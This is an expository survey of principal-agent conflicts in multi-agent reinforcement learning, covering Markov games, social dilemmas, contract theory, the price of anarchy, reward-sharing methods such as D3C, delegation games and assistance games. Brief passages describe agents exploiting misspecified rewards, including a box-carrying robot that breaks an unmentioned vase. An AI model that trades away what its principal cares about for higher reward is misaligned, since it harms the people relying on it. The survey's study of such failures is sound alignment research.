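# Misaligned principal and agent objectives in multi-agent reinforcement learning: the main approaches

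## Learning agents, rewards and principals

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment, so each one changes the conditions the others face. Often someone outside the group also cares about the outcome, such as a city that wants traffic to flow, a firm that runs a fleet of robots, or a regulator that oversees a market. Economists call this party the principal. It has its own objective and influences the learners, called agents, but does not act for them. Each agent gets better at earning whatever reward it receives, and that reward may not match the principal's objective. Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a navigation app that benefits when drivers explore new routes, although a driver who explores one mostly risks arriving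 late.

### How a single agent learns

Reinforcement learning starts from a loop. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on both, and the agent receives a number, the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing: it gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode, with later rewards usually discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

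return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now. States, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and the discount make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything relevant to predicting the next one.

A value function gives the return an agent can expect from each state if it follows a certain policy. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, computes one for a corridor of three cells. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Entering the right-hand cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. An agent that walks right from the middle cell has a 0.8 chance of the reward and a 0.2 chance of staying there, in which case its expected return is the same but discounted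 by one step. So V(middle) = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V(middle), which gives 0.976. The same reasoning gives 0.857 for the left-hand cell.

That calculation needs the probabilities, and a learning agent usually has to do without them. Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, keeps a running estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and corrects it after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

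The bracket is the difference between the agent's new estimate (the reward r plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state s′) and its old one, and α sets how far the old estimate moves toward the new one. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes tries another at random. The rule has no term for the designer's intentions, so whatever the designer wants has to reach the agent through r.

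### Several agents, several rewards

A Markov decision process models only one learner and treats any other agent as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. In 1994, Michael Littman's *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* proposed a wider model, the Markov game, to machine-learning researchers. Game theorists call it a "stochastic game", an idea Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. A Markov game keeps the states and the discount factor but gives every agent its own set of actions and reward function. The next state depends on the actions all the agents take at once.

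Each agent now has its own value function, which depends on every agent's policy. A policy can therefore be optimal for an agent only relative to the other agents' policies. The policy that earns an agent the most reward given what the others do is called its best response, and it keeps changing because the others are learning too.

Much then depends on how the reward functions relate to one another. Huh and Mohapatra (2023), in their survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish cooperative, adversarial and mixed settings:

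- With a shared reward, every agent receives the same number. It is clear what the best joint behaviour is, and the difficulty lies in getting separate agents to settle on the same version of it.
- With opposed rewards, one agent's gain is the other's loss, as in chess. Game theorists call this zero-sum.
- In a mixed-motive game the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Garrido-Merchán places here every market and every system whose agents have separate owners.

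Whether the agents' rewards agree with each other does not determine whether the agents agree with the principal. Sellers who fix prices together may have identical rewards, but they all conflict with a regulator who wants low prices. A principal who wants to produce a strong chess player may be content for two agents to compete.

Three equilibrium concepts describe possible stable outcomes of such interactions. In a Nash equilibrium, every agent's policy is a best response to the others' policies, so no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, a leader commits first to the policy that maximizes its own payoff, given that the other agents will observe that policy and best respond to it. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of a sequential game in which each agent's policy remains a best response from every point the game could reach, which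 rules out threats that no agent would carry out. A leader that commits once can receive a different payoff from a principal that chooses again at each step.

An equilibrium is a consistency condition on the agents' strategies. Learners may fail to reach one, and any they do reach may be bad for all of them.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In the standard small example, two agents each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the row agent's payoff.

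| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other agent cooperates, an agent earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other defects, it earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is the best response either way, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Its total payoff is 2, while mutual cooperation has a total of 6. A principal who wants the highest total therefore prefers mutual cooperation. Garrido-Merchán remarks that a designer who asks only for "equilibrium" has implicitly chosen the lower total.

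Repeating the prisoner's dilemma reduces this conflict somewhat. If each agent cooperates until the other defects and then defects permanently, steady cooperation earns each agent 3/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. An agent that defects earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation does at least as well when γ is 0.5 or more, so patient agents that remember past play can sustain the joint reward of 6 per round as an equilibrium. But permanent defection is also an equilibrium, and naive learners, which treat each other as part of the environment, converge to it.

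### The principal-agent problem

Economists studied the principal's problem well before anyone trained agents in Markov games. Their usual examples are an employer and a worker, or an insurer and a driver. The principal (the employer or insurer) and the agent want different things, and the principal cannot order the behaviour it wants because it cannot see what the agent does.

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, gave the problem a form that later work still uses. The agent chooses an effort level, which combines with luck to produce an outcome, such as a sum of money. The agent finds effort unpleasant and the principal does not bear that burden, so their objectives differ. The principal sees the outcome but not the effort (a hidden action), so it must offer a contract, a payment rule fixed in advance, that depends only on what it sees. It looks for the contract that is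 best for itself under two constraints. The agent must do well enough to accept the contract, and the effort the principal is counting on must be what the agent would choose under it.

If the principal could observe effort, it could demand the right amount and penalise anything less, a result economists call the first-best. When effort is hidden, the principal has to settle for a second-best, which is strictly worse under Holmstrom's assumptions. In his example, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine runs, on average, before it breaks down. If the owner can see that effort, the repairman earns a flat 1/4 and makes an effort of 1. With hidden effort, the repairman would make no effort for a flat wage, so the owner ties pay to running time, starting from 1/16 for a machine that fails at once. Effort still drops to 1/2, and Holmstrom's welfare measure, a weighted sum of what the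 two sides get, falls from 3/4 to 9/16. He also proved that any further information about the agent's action, however imperfect, can make both sides better off, which is a reason to spend money on monitoring.

Holmstrom's derivation replaced the agent's choice of effort with the condition from calculus that a small change in effort gains the agent nothing. This substitution can fail because the condition may also hold at an effort level that is not the agent's best. Grossman and Hart (1983), in *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem*, avoided this problem by finding the best way to induce the agent to choose each action, then comparing the actions. If the agent's utility separates into a part for pay and a part for effort, finding the best way to induce a given action is a convex optimisation problem, for which solution methods are well understood.

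Holmstrom assumes that the agent, like the repairman, dislikes risk, which makes pay that depends on luck an expensive way to motivate him. If the agent is indifferent to risk, the incentive problem can disappear, because the principal could sell it the entire project for a fixed fee and let it keep the proceeds. Ordinary reinforcement learners are indifferent to risk in this sense because they maximise expected return. In the model that Ivanov and colleagues use, the problem remains because the agent has limited liability, which means that payments to it can never be negative and the principal cannot charge the fee.

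A different problem is hidden information, where the agent knows something the principal does not, such as its own ability or how much it values an item, and may gain by misreporting it. The remedy is a set of rules under which an honest report is also the agent's best one, which economists call incentive compatible. The classic example is an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder that values the item at 10 and faces a rival bid of 7 gains 3 by bidding either 10 or 12, and nothing by bidding 5. If it valued the item at only 5, a bid of 8 would win it at a loss of 2. The bidder gains nothing by lying because its bid determines whether it wins but not the price it then pays.

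### How the two subjects met

Littman's framework gave each agent its own reward function, allowing the agents' interests to conflict. Littman solved only the case of two agents with exactly opposed rewards, and noted that this restriction left no room for cooperation.

Mixed motives became prominent with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network holds the estimates. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) objected that the prisoner's dilemma treats cooperation as a single action. In real life, cooperation extends over time and comes in degrees, and each party has only partial information about what the other is doing. They therefore applied the labels "cooperate" and "defect" to policies instead of actions. R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, S for cooperating with a defector and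 T for defecting against a cooperator. A social dilemma requires R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, together with at least one motive to defect, either greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). The payoffs R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 5 meet all these conditions. A Markov game is a sequential social dilemma if some set of cooperative policies and some set of defecting policies, played against each other, earn long-run returns that also meet them.

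In Gathering, one of their two games, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the rival. Firing gives no direct reward. Agents trained with scarce apples or long removals learned to fire often, while those trained with plentiful apples fired less. The researchers treated aggressive policies as defection and peaceful ones as cooperation, and played them against each other. The resulting payoff matrix was a prisoner's dilemma. Wolfpack, a hunting game in which a capture rewards both agents if both are near the prey, also produced a prisoner's dilemma. Yet the same change to the set-up encouraged cooperation in one game and discouraged it in the other. A payoff matrix can therefore show that a conflict exists without reliably predicting how learning agents will respond to it.

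Those experiments have no principal. Ivanov and colleagues add one, an outside party that pays the agents in order to maximize social welfare, the sum of all agents' returns. Such a party sometimes exists in practice, as with the navigation app. In many other studies, "the principal" is only a convenient name for what would be good for the group and doesn't refer to an actual party.

### Two standard test environments

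According to *Searching with Opponent-Awareness* (2021), Lerer and Peysakhovich proposed the Coin Game as a more complex alternative to the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A red and a blue agent move about a grid where red and blue coins appear. Under the usual rules, which the software library *JaxMARL* (2023) implements, an agent gains 1 point for any coin it collects, and the other agent loses 2 points if the coin was its colour. If both agents collect coins regardless of colour, half the coins penalise the other agent and the average reward is zero. Scores from different versions of the game are not comparable. In the version used by Ivanov and colleagues, for example, a coin of an agent's own colour is worth five times as much to it as one of the other colour.

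Cleanup, also written Clean Up, is a seven-player game. In *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), each apple from an orchard gives a reward of 1. Pollution builds up in a nearby river and slows the apples' growth, and an agent has to leave the orchard to clean the river. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) uses a version in which no apples grow once pollution reaches 40%.

An agent cooperates in the Coin Game by leaving the other player's coins alone, whereas in Cleanup it has to clean the river without reward while others eat apples. One agent cleaning is seldom enough. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) notes that a single player would need a long time to clean the river because pollution keeps accumulating.

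### What the principal controls

What a principal can do about any of this depends on its hold over the agents.

A firm that trains its own warehouse robots writes their reward functions and can inspect and retrain them at will. In the prisoner's dilemma, such a designer could reward each agent with the sum of both agents' payoffs, so that an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 5 instead of the 6 it would get by cooperating. Much research assumes this level of control, but Ivanov and colleagues object that the assumption gives the designer unrealistic freedom and ignores the cost of the interventions.

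When other people own the agents, the principal may only be able to add to or subtract from the agents' earnings. In the prisoner's dilemma, a fine of more than 2 for defecting would be enough, provided the principal can see who defected and has the power to collect. Bonuses don't require that power, but they cost the principal money. In practice, this position is not always clearly distinct from owning the agents. In one Coin Game experiment in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a separate planning agent influences two learners through extra rewards and penalties, which resembles taxation from outside, but it also receives the exact value function that each learner uses, which no tax office has.

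The weakest principal controls only one of many agents, like the owner of one trading program in a large market. It cannot change the other agents' rewards or pay them to behave differently. It can influence them only through its own agent's behavior, for instance by answering defection with defection, and this works only if the others learn from the experience.

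## Stating the conflict and measuring its size

The choice of method depends on five things: how much power the principal has over the agents' rewards, what it can observe, whether it can commit itself in advance, whether there are other principals, and whether its payments cost it anything. Each answer rules out some methods. This assumes that the principal can write down its objective. If it can't, it needs agents that learn the objective from people, a family of methods known as assistance games.

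### Five questions about the principal

A principal that doesn't write the agents' rewards can still influence the agents in two ways. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) borrows terms for both from economics. A decision rule limits which outcomes can happen, and a transfer rule attaches payments or penalties to them. A city that closes a road uses a decision rule, while one that charges a toll uses a transfer rule. The agents may also be able to change their own rewards by agreeing to share them. If nobody can change the rewards, the principal can act only through an agent of its own.

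A principal that sees actions can reward or fine them directly. One that sees only outcomes faces Holmstrom's problem of hidden action and has to pay for results. In an example from Rauba and colleagues, hard work costs a worker at a gold mine 10 and raises the chance of a find worth 2,000 from one third to two thirds. Without a find, the mine yields 500. If pay doesn't depend on the result, the worker shirks and the owner's expected profit is 1,000. With a bonus of 100 for a find, working hard adds about 33 to the worker's expected pay, more than the 10 it costs, and the owner's expected profit rises to about 1,433. A principal that sees only reports, such as what passengers say a trip is worth to them, needs rules that make it in the agents' interest to report honestly, as the second-price auction does.

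Contracts and taxes also depend on commitment. If the principal would rather keep a bonus once the work is done, an agent has no reason to work for it, and a learning agent that repeatedly goes unpaid will stop working for bonuses. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) list several ways to make a promise binding: reputation, legal contracts, "smart contracts" (code that pays out when preset conditions hold), and programs that can inspect one another's code before playing on their owners' behalf. A principal with none of these needs a scheme it would still want to carry out at every later step, as in a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

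The number of principals affects who gets the gains. *Contracts with Cooperating Principals* (2026) considers principals who jointly design their contracts with an agent. With k copies of the same contract problem, the principals can collect almost all of the social welfare as k grows, missing a fraction of at most order √(log k / k) and leaving the agent with practically nothing. If each principal has its own agent, the principals may also be in conflict, and the problem becomes a delegation game, which this section covers later.

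Finally, payments may or may not cost the principal money. Inside a training program, the principal can set a reward of a million as easily as a reward of 2. A principal that spends real money will look for the cheapest payments that make cooperation a dominant strategy, which is a problem of contract design. It also faces a limit that *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2022) takes as its starting point. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each privately know what an item is worth to them, no scheme can guarantee the best total outcome, a balanced budget, voluntary participation and incentive compatibility all at once. A principal in a similar position has to relax at least one of these, for example by paying a subsidy or making participation compulsory.

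| What is true of the principal | Methods to consider |
| --- | --- |
| It writes every agent's reward | Team training, or self-play if it wants strong competitors |
| It can pay and commit, but sees only outcomes | Contracts |
| It can pay or charge agents for actions while they learn | Taxes, learned incentives and steering |
| The agents can bind themselves to share rewards | Reward transfer, D3C |
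| It controls one agent among many | Opponent shaping |
| It cannot write its objective down | Assistance games |
| It is one of several, each with its own agent | Better control of each agent, plus agreements between agents or principals |

### The price of anarchy

The next step is to measure how much the principal loses from the conflict and how hard the conflict would be to remove, which are separate quantities. Rauba and colleagues call the gap between what the principal intended and what the system does agency loss. Most measures from game theory are narrower because they take the sum of the agents' returns as the goal, so they give the principal's loss only if that sum is what the principal wants.

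The best-known measure is the price of anarchy. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, define it as the highest social welfare that any joint choice can produce, divided by the social welfare of the worst Nash equilibrium. In the standard prisoner's dilemma these totals are 6 and 2, so the price of anarchy is 3. A value of 1 means that every equilibrium is as good as the best outcome. When a game is stated in costs, the price of anarchy is the worst equilibrium's cost divided by the lowest possible cost, so a higher number is still worse.

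The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead of the worst. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma it is also 3, because the game has only one equilibrium. When patient agents repeat the game, steady cooperation and permanent defection are both equilibria, so the price of stability falls to 1 while the price of anarchy stays at 3. The gap between the two numbers shows how much a principal could gain by moving agents from the worst equilibrium to the best without changing their rewards.

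*The route to chaos in routing games* (2019) explains that when the price of anarchy is low, any learning process that settles at an equilibrium will perform nearly as well as possible. A high price of anarchy isn't always bad for the principal, however. Apt and Schäfer point out that when firms compete by choosing how much to produce, customers pay more at the firms' joint optimum than at equilibrium, so a regulator would want the firms to stay at equilibrium.

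### The self-interest level

The price of anarchy gives the size of the loss but not how much the rewards would have to change to prevent it. Willis and colleagues measure that by letting agents share. In the two-agent case, each agent keeps a fraction s of its own reward and gives the rest to the other:

new reward = s × own reward + (1 − s) × other's reward

In the prisoner's dilemma above, a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the other agent cooperates, cooperating gives 3s + 3(1 − s) = 3 and defecting gives 5s + 0(1 − s) = 5s, so cooperating is at least as good when s is 0.6 or less. If the other agent defects, cooperating gives 5(1 − s) and defecting gives 1, so cooperating is at least as good when s is 0.8 or less. Cooperation is therefore dominant, meaning at least as good as defecting whatever the other agent does, when s is 0.6 or less, though at exactly 0.6 an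 agent facing a cooperator is indifferent. The game's self-interest level is 0.6, which means each agent can keep up to 60% of what it earns and still have reason to cooperate.

In the version of the dilemma that Willis and colleagues use, a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5, and the level is 0.75. The price of anarchy is 3 in both versions, so selfishness wastes the same share of the possible welfare, but their version takes considerably less sharing to fix.

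Apt and Schäfer had earlier proposed a related measure, the selfishness level. It is the smallest α such that adding α times the social welfare to every agent's payoff makes a welfare-maximizing outcome a Nash equilibrium. In the standard dilemma this requires 3 + 6α ≥ 5 + 5α, so the selfishness level is 2. They also proved that for any positive selfishness level and any price of stability above 1, some game has both, so neither value can be inferred from the other. Willis and colleagues object that the selfishness level leaves the source of the additional reward unexplained. Under their own scheme, agents only redistribute what they have already earned.

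With more than two agents, the self-interest level depends on who shares with whom. Suppose that each agent gains 1 by defecting and provides a benefit of 3 to others by cooperating. If the benefit is spread evenly over everyone else, the self-interest level is 3/(3 + (n − 1)) for n agents, which is 0.6 for three agents and 0.25 for ten. If each agent's cooperation benefits only one neighbour, sharing equally with everyone else gives the same low levels, because most of the shared reward goes to agents whose behaviour doesn't affect the giver. If each agent shares only with the agent whose cooperation benefits it, everyone can keep 75% of their reward, however large the group.

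Willis and colleagues find such minimal transfers with a linear program. It computes the table of shares that maximises the smallest share any agent keeps, under constraints ensuring that no agent ever gains by defecting. The number of constraints slightly more than doubles with each additional agent. In one test game, a laptop took 86 seconds for 17 agents, and the time roughly tripled with each agent added.

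### Estimating the level in larger games

That calculation requires a complete payoff table, which nobody can write for a game like Cleanup. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* uses training runs instead. The researchers first train the agents to be selfish, then make them share more and more of their rewards until the group's performance peaks. They start with selfish agents because if even these learn to cooperate at some value of s, cooperation is probably the only outcome that learning can settle on at that value.

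The researchers used Cleanup and two other games from the Melting Pot suite. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples from patches that never regrow once someone takes the last apple. In Externality Mushrooms, five agents choose between mushrooms that reward only the eater and mushrooms that also reward others. The researchers began training with one agent and added others one at a time. In Commons Harvest, the orchard survived with two to four agents and collapsed with five or more, as each agent bore less of the harm from overpicking.

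They then lowered s in steps, training for 9,000 episodes at each step, and repeated the whole procedure from five random starting points. The estimate is the largest s at which total reward was not statistically worse than at the best-performing value. For Commons Harvest it lay between 0.29 and 0.33, with total reward averaging 540 at s = 0.29 and 295 at s = 0.33. For Cleanup it lay between 0.25 and 0.29. With seven agents, s = 0.29 means that an agent values its own apple about two and a half times as much as an apple eaten by any one other agent. Cooperation in these games therefore takes a lot of sharing, but less than an equal split (s = 1/7). In one Cleanup run, an agent cleaned full-time, picked no apples, and got all its reward from its share of the others' apples.

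These thresholds are less precise than the 0.6 for the prisoner's dilemma. Five runs is a small sample, and in Cleanup 0.29 was rejected on a p-value of 0.06, with a cut-off of 0.1. The results also depend on the agents' earlier training. Agents that had learned the game alone, and so had no selfish habits toward others, reached cooperation at values of s somewhat above the estimate, though more slowly. The benchmark is the best result these learners achieved, which may be well below the best possible. In Commons Harvest, all seven cooperating agents together collected less than a single agent had collected alone.

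Externality Mushrooms turned out not to be a social dilemma. Sharing rewards didn't help, because eating the mushrooms that benefit everyone makes more of them grow, which increases even a selfish agent's reward in the long run. Agents that began training in the full group never discovered this and did badly. A principal who saw only their low scores could easily have blamed a conflict of interest and spent money on incentives, when the problem was that the agents had learned poorly.

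Another check takes less computation and can run during training. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) calculates two directions for adjusting an agent's policy, one that most increases the agent's own return and one that most increases the group's average. It counts a conflict whenever they are more than 90 degrees apart. The check detects when a conflict arises but doesn't measure how much reward it would take to remove it.

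All these methods need the agents' rewards, which an outside principal may not know. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) estimates from recorded behaviour what each agent wants for itself and how much weight it gives to others. This weight ranges from −1, where the agent values harming others as much as its own welfare, to 1, where it values others' welfare as much as its own. The method assumes that agents act nearly optimally, so it may treat a mistake as a preference.

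### Letting agents mix their losses

Gemp and colleagues developed D3C, a method that lets agents reduce the price of anarchy while they learn. Each agent decides what share of its loss (its reward with the sign reversed) to pass to each of the others. The shares, including the one it keeps, add up to 1, so the group's total loss doesn't change. Each agent starts by keeping 99% of its own loss.

Computing the price of anarchy exactly requires finding both the best outcome and the worst equilibrium, which is infeasible in a large game. D3C instead uses an upper bound on the price of anarchy over the short range of strategies between the agents' current ones and those their next learning step would produce. Each agent can estimate this bound as it learns. To reduce it, agents keep their current shares while the loss is falling and change them when it rises. In the reinforcement-learning version,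 an agent tries a small random change to its shares, holds it for a number of training steps, and moves the other way if its results get worse.

One test used a traffic network with four drivers. Without a certain shortcut, the drivers split evenly between two routes and each trip takes 65 minutes. Once the shortcut opens, every driver gains by taking it whatever the others do, and all four trips then take 80 minutes. The price of anarchy is 80/65, or about 1.23. Ordinary learners ended up at 80 minutes, while D3C drivers came close to the optimum on average. In the Coin Game, D3C agents approached the returns of agents trained on the joint total, although they sometimes temporarily resumed taking each other's coins. In a five-agent version of Cleanup, they earned more than selfish learners, both individually and as a group. D3C agents took turns cleaning and eating, whereas agents trained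 on the total alone always split into two cleaners and three eaters.

Willis and colleagues criticise D3C for stopping short of the best outcome, which they attribute to its penalty on sharing. That explanation doesn't fit the experiments very well, since Gemp and colleagues set the penalty to zero in all of them except the Coin Game, where it was tiny. A more practical concern is that the method requires every agent to broadcast its reward to the others, without checking that the broadcasts are true. D3C therefore suits a principal that can install the learning rule in every agent better than one dealing with rivals' agents.

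### Several principals with one agent each

When each principal has its own agent, a bad result can come from a failure of control, where an agent does not do what its principal wants, or a failure of cooperation, where the agents work badly together. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) models this as two games in which only the agents act. Both games have the same actions, but one uses the agents' payoffs and the other uses the principals'.

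In one example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beach road. Each car's reward is 6 for the motorway and 2 for the beach road, but if both take the same road, each loses 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. The motorway is the better choice for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3 each. This is a failure of cooperation, because splitting up would give them 6 and 2, a higher total. If one of the passengers would rather have seen the beach, it is also a failure of control.

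Either fault can come from alignment (what the agents want) or from capability (how well they pursue it). That gives four measures, each running from 0 to 1:

- Individual alignment compares an agent's preferences with its principal's. Two payoff functions can express the same preferences in different units, so the method first puts them on a common scale and then measures the distance between them. Identical preferences score 1 and opposite ones score 0.
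- Individual capability is how close an agent comes to its best response. An agent that achieves 90% of the range between its worst and best replies to the others scores 0.9.
- Collective alignment is how close each agent's preferences are to the welfare of the whole group, with more weight on agents that have more at stake.
- Collective capability is how much of the welfare that selfish play would waste the agents manage to recover, whether by communication, commitments or other means.

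All four can vary independently. The outcome of interest is the principals' welfare regret, the gap between the best average payoff they could have had and the one they get. Sourbut and colleagues prove a bound on it, which in simplified form is:

regret ≤ misalignment + r × [loss from mistakes + (1 − collective capability) × loss from selfishness] + remainder

The loss from selfishness is the difference between the best outcome and the worst equilibrium, which the price of anarchy expresses as a ratio. The factor r converts the agents' units into the principals'. The remainder disappears if that conversion is the same for every pair, or if the agents all have the same objective. Collective alignment appears in a separate bound, on the gap between the best available outcome and an ideal one in which everyone gets their favourite result at once.

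Perfect control of each agent does not guarantee a good outcome for the principals. In some games, every agent shares its principal's preferences exactly and always plays a best response, yet the only equilibrium wastes almost all the welfare at stake. This can happen even when the agents' interests are almost identical. Even if all the agents are perfectly capable and each is aligned with its own principal, the outcome may not maximize the principals' total welfare. For example, an agent whose payoffs are ten times as large as everyone else's gets ten times the weight in the agents' total, even if its principal cares no more than the others do. The outcome is then only Pareto-optimal, meaning that no principal could do better without another doing worse.

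In experiments on small random games with about ten outcomes each, the researchers varied one of the four measures at a time and held the other three at 0.9. The principals' welfare rose with each measure, and it depended more on alignment than on capability. They suggest this is because coordination is easy in small games, so the ranking may not carry over to larger ones, where the bounds were also looser. When they tried to estimate the measures from samples of play, alignment was much easier to estimate than capability, because measuring capability requires comparing what agents achieved with outcomes that may never have occurred.

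Tighter control can make cooperation worse. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) considers guardrails, which are limits that a principal places on its own agent's actions. Its example uses the stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. A guardrail that turns every choice into "hare" still allows the action that the agent would have picked as best for itself, so it does no harm when each agent is judged separately. But it prevents the hunters from catching the stag, which would bring higher joint welfare.

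### Where the measures mislead

The measures can give conflicting results for the same game, and some change even when the agents' behaviour stays the same. In the stag hunt in the table, each agent gets 4 if both hunt the stag and 1 if both hunt hares. If only one hunts hares, that agent gets 3 and the other gets 0.

| Game | Price of anarchy | Price of stability | Selfishness level | Self-interest level |
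| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| The same, with 10 added to every payoff | 1.18 | 1.18 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |

Adding 10 to every payoff changes no agent's choices, but it lowers the price of anarchy from 3 to 26/22 because the same loss is now a smaller share of the total. A principal could therefore improve its score without changing what the agents do. The bonus doesn't affect the self-interest level or the selfishness level. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, found a more serious version of the problem in congestion games, where a resource costs more to use the more agents use it. If the cost rises in a straight line, a well-known result caps the price of anarchy at 5/2, but only if the line doesn't start below zero. A shared machine that takes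 1 second for the first job and 2 for each later one breaks this condition, because its cost line is 2x − 1, which equals −1 at x = 0. If such costs are allowed, the price of anarchy has no upper bound.

Every measure here that is based on a sum of payoffs depends on the units of each agent's rewards. If we multiply the row agent's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma by 3, its preferences stay the same, but mutual cooperation, with a total of 12, is no longer the best outcome. The highest total is now 15, when the row agent defects and the other cooperates. The sums are meaningful only if the agents' rewards are in a common unit, and when the agents have different owners, someone has to decide how to convert them.

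The choice of equilibrium matters just as much. In the stag hunt, hunting together is already an equilibrium, so there is no conflict by either the price of stability or the selfishness level. The price of anarchy is 4 because it is based on the worst equilibrium, in which the hunters end up with hares. Which measure is more useful depends on which equilibrium the agents reach. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes language-model agents that cooperated less and less in a group stag hunt as training went on, although their written reasoning didn't become more selfish. They explained that relying on others was risky. One agent, for example, had seen only four hunters choose the stag and needed at least five others to join it. In such cases, assurance about what the others will do may be a better remedy than larger rewards.

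The worst equilibrium can also be one that learners would never reach. Piliouras and colleagues show that in several textbook congestion games, the equilibria that produce the highest price of anarchy are unstable and learning agents move away from them, so the measure is too pessimistic for those games. The price of anarchy can also be far too optimistic, because learners may never settle at an equilibrium. In networks with very many users, where delay rises as the p-th power of traffic, the price of anarchy grows more slowly than p. Yet standard learning rules that respond strongly to delays can cycle or behave chaotically, with an average cost 2^p times the minimum (16 times for p = 4). *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026) proposes a "Price of Learning" for such cases, which measures inefficiency at each moment of training without assuming equilibrium.

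Sourbut and colleagues prove that for any error rate, however small, there is a game whose equilibria are all ideal but in which agents that fall short of their best responses by that much can lose almost everything. In many games such errors do much less damage, but a calculation that assumes perfect play can't identify which games these are, so agents still need to be tested after training. Wrong beliefs can also keep agents from accepting a remedy. In the game of chicken, where each driver wants the other to swerve, a driver who is sure that the other will swerve has no reason to sign a sharing agreement, even one at the exact level that Willis and colleagues calculate.

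## When the principal cannot fully state what it wants

The measures in the previous section require a written specification of the principal's payoff, but often nobody can write a complete one. If the reward function omits something the principal cares about, a conflict arises even with a single agent that has no goals of its own, because the agent will give up any amount of what was omitted for a slightly higher reward.

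### Incomplete contracts

Employers can't fully state what they want from workers either. A complete contract, which states what the worker receives for every action in every possible situation, would align the two sides perfectly, but nobody can write one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that designers misspecify rewards for similar reasons. Neither a lawyer nor a designer can think of every circumstance, and working through the foreseeable ones is expensive. Just as a contract can't depend on things that a court is unable to verify, a reward function can't depend on things that no known method can teach a machine to recognise. The parties to a contract also leave some gaps deliberately because they expect to renegotiate when they know more, and a designer may likewise plan to revise a reward function after the first trials.

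In an example from earlier work on AI safety, a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. It learned the job in an empty room, but now a vase stands in its path. The reward function doesn't mention vases, so the robot knocks it over. A worker paid per box will walk around the vase even if her written contract doesn't mention it, because the contract also has implied terms. If she breaks the vase, she may have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. Courts supply some of these implied terms when they fill gaps in contracts, and social norms supply the rest, but the robot has no equivalent.

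A penalty for broken vases would help in this room but not in general. If the boxes contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody will care about the vase, unless it is sacred to those patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore conjecture that agents will need to be able to predict which actions a community would condemn and count that condemnation against them, but they don't say how to build such agents.

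They also draw a more immediate lesson from economics. When the principal can measure only part of a job, it may be better to weaken the incentive for that part. Paying the worker more per box, for example, gives the worker more reason to rush past the vase.

### Assistance games

A principal can also leave the reward open and have the agent learn it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described this as a Markov game between a human and a robot, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. The human is the principal, who in this case also acts. The game runs as follows:

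1. Chance draws a starting state and a parameter θ that fixes what the principal wants. The principal sees θ. The agent knows only how probable each value was.
2. At each step both observe the state, choose actions and see what the other did.
3. One reward function, which depends on θ, applies to both of them.
4. The agent updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, giving more weight to the values of θ that make the principal's action likely.

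In the economists' version of the problem, the worker has desires of her own. Here the principal and agent share a reward, and they conflict only because the agent does not know θ. Paying the agent would therefore not help, although it suits a principal that can already state its goal. The shared reward already gives the principal a reason to teach and the agent a reason to learn, so neither needs a separate reward for doing so.

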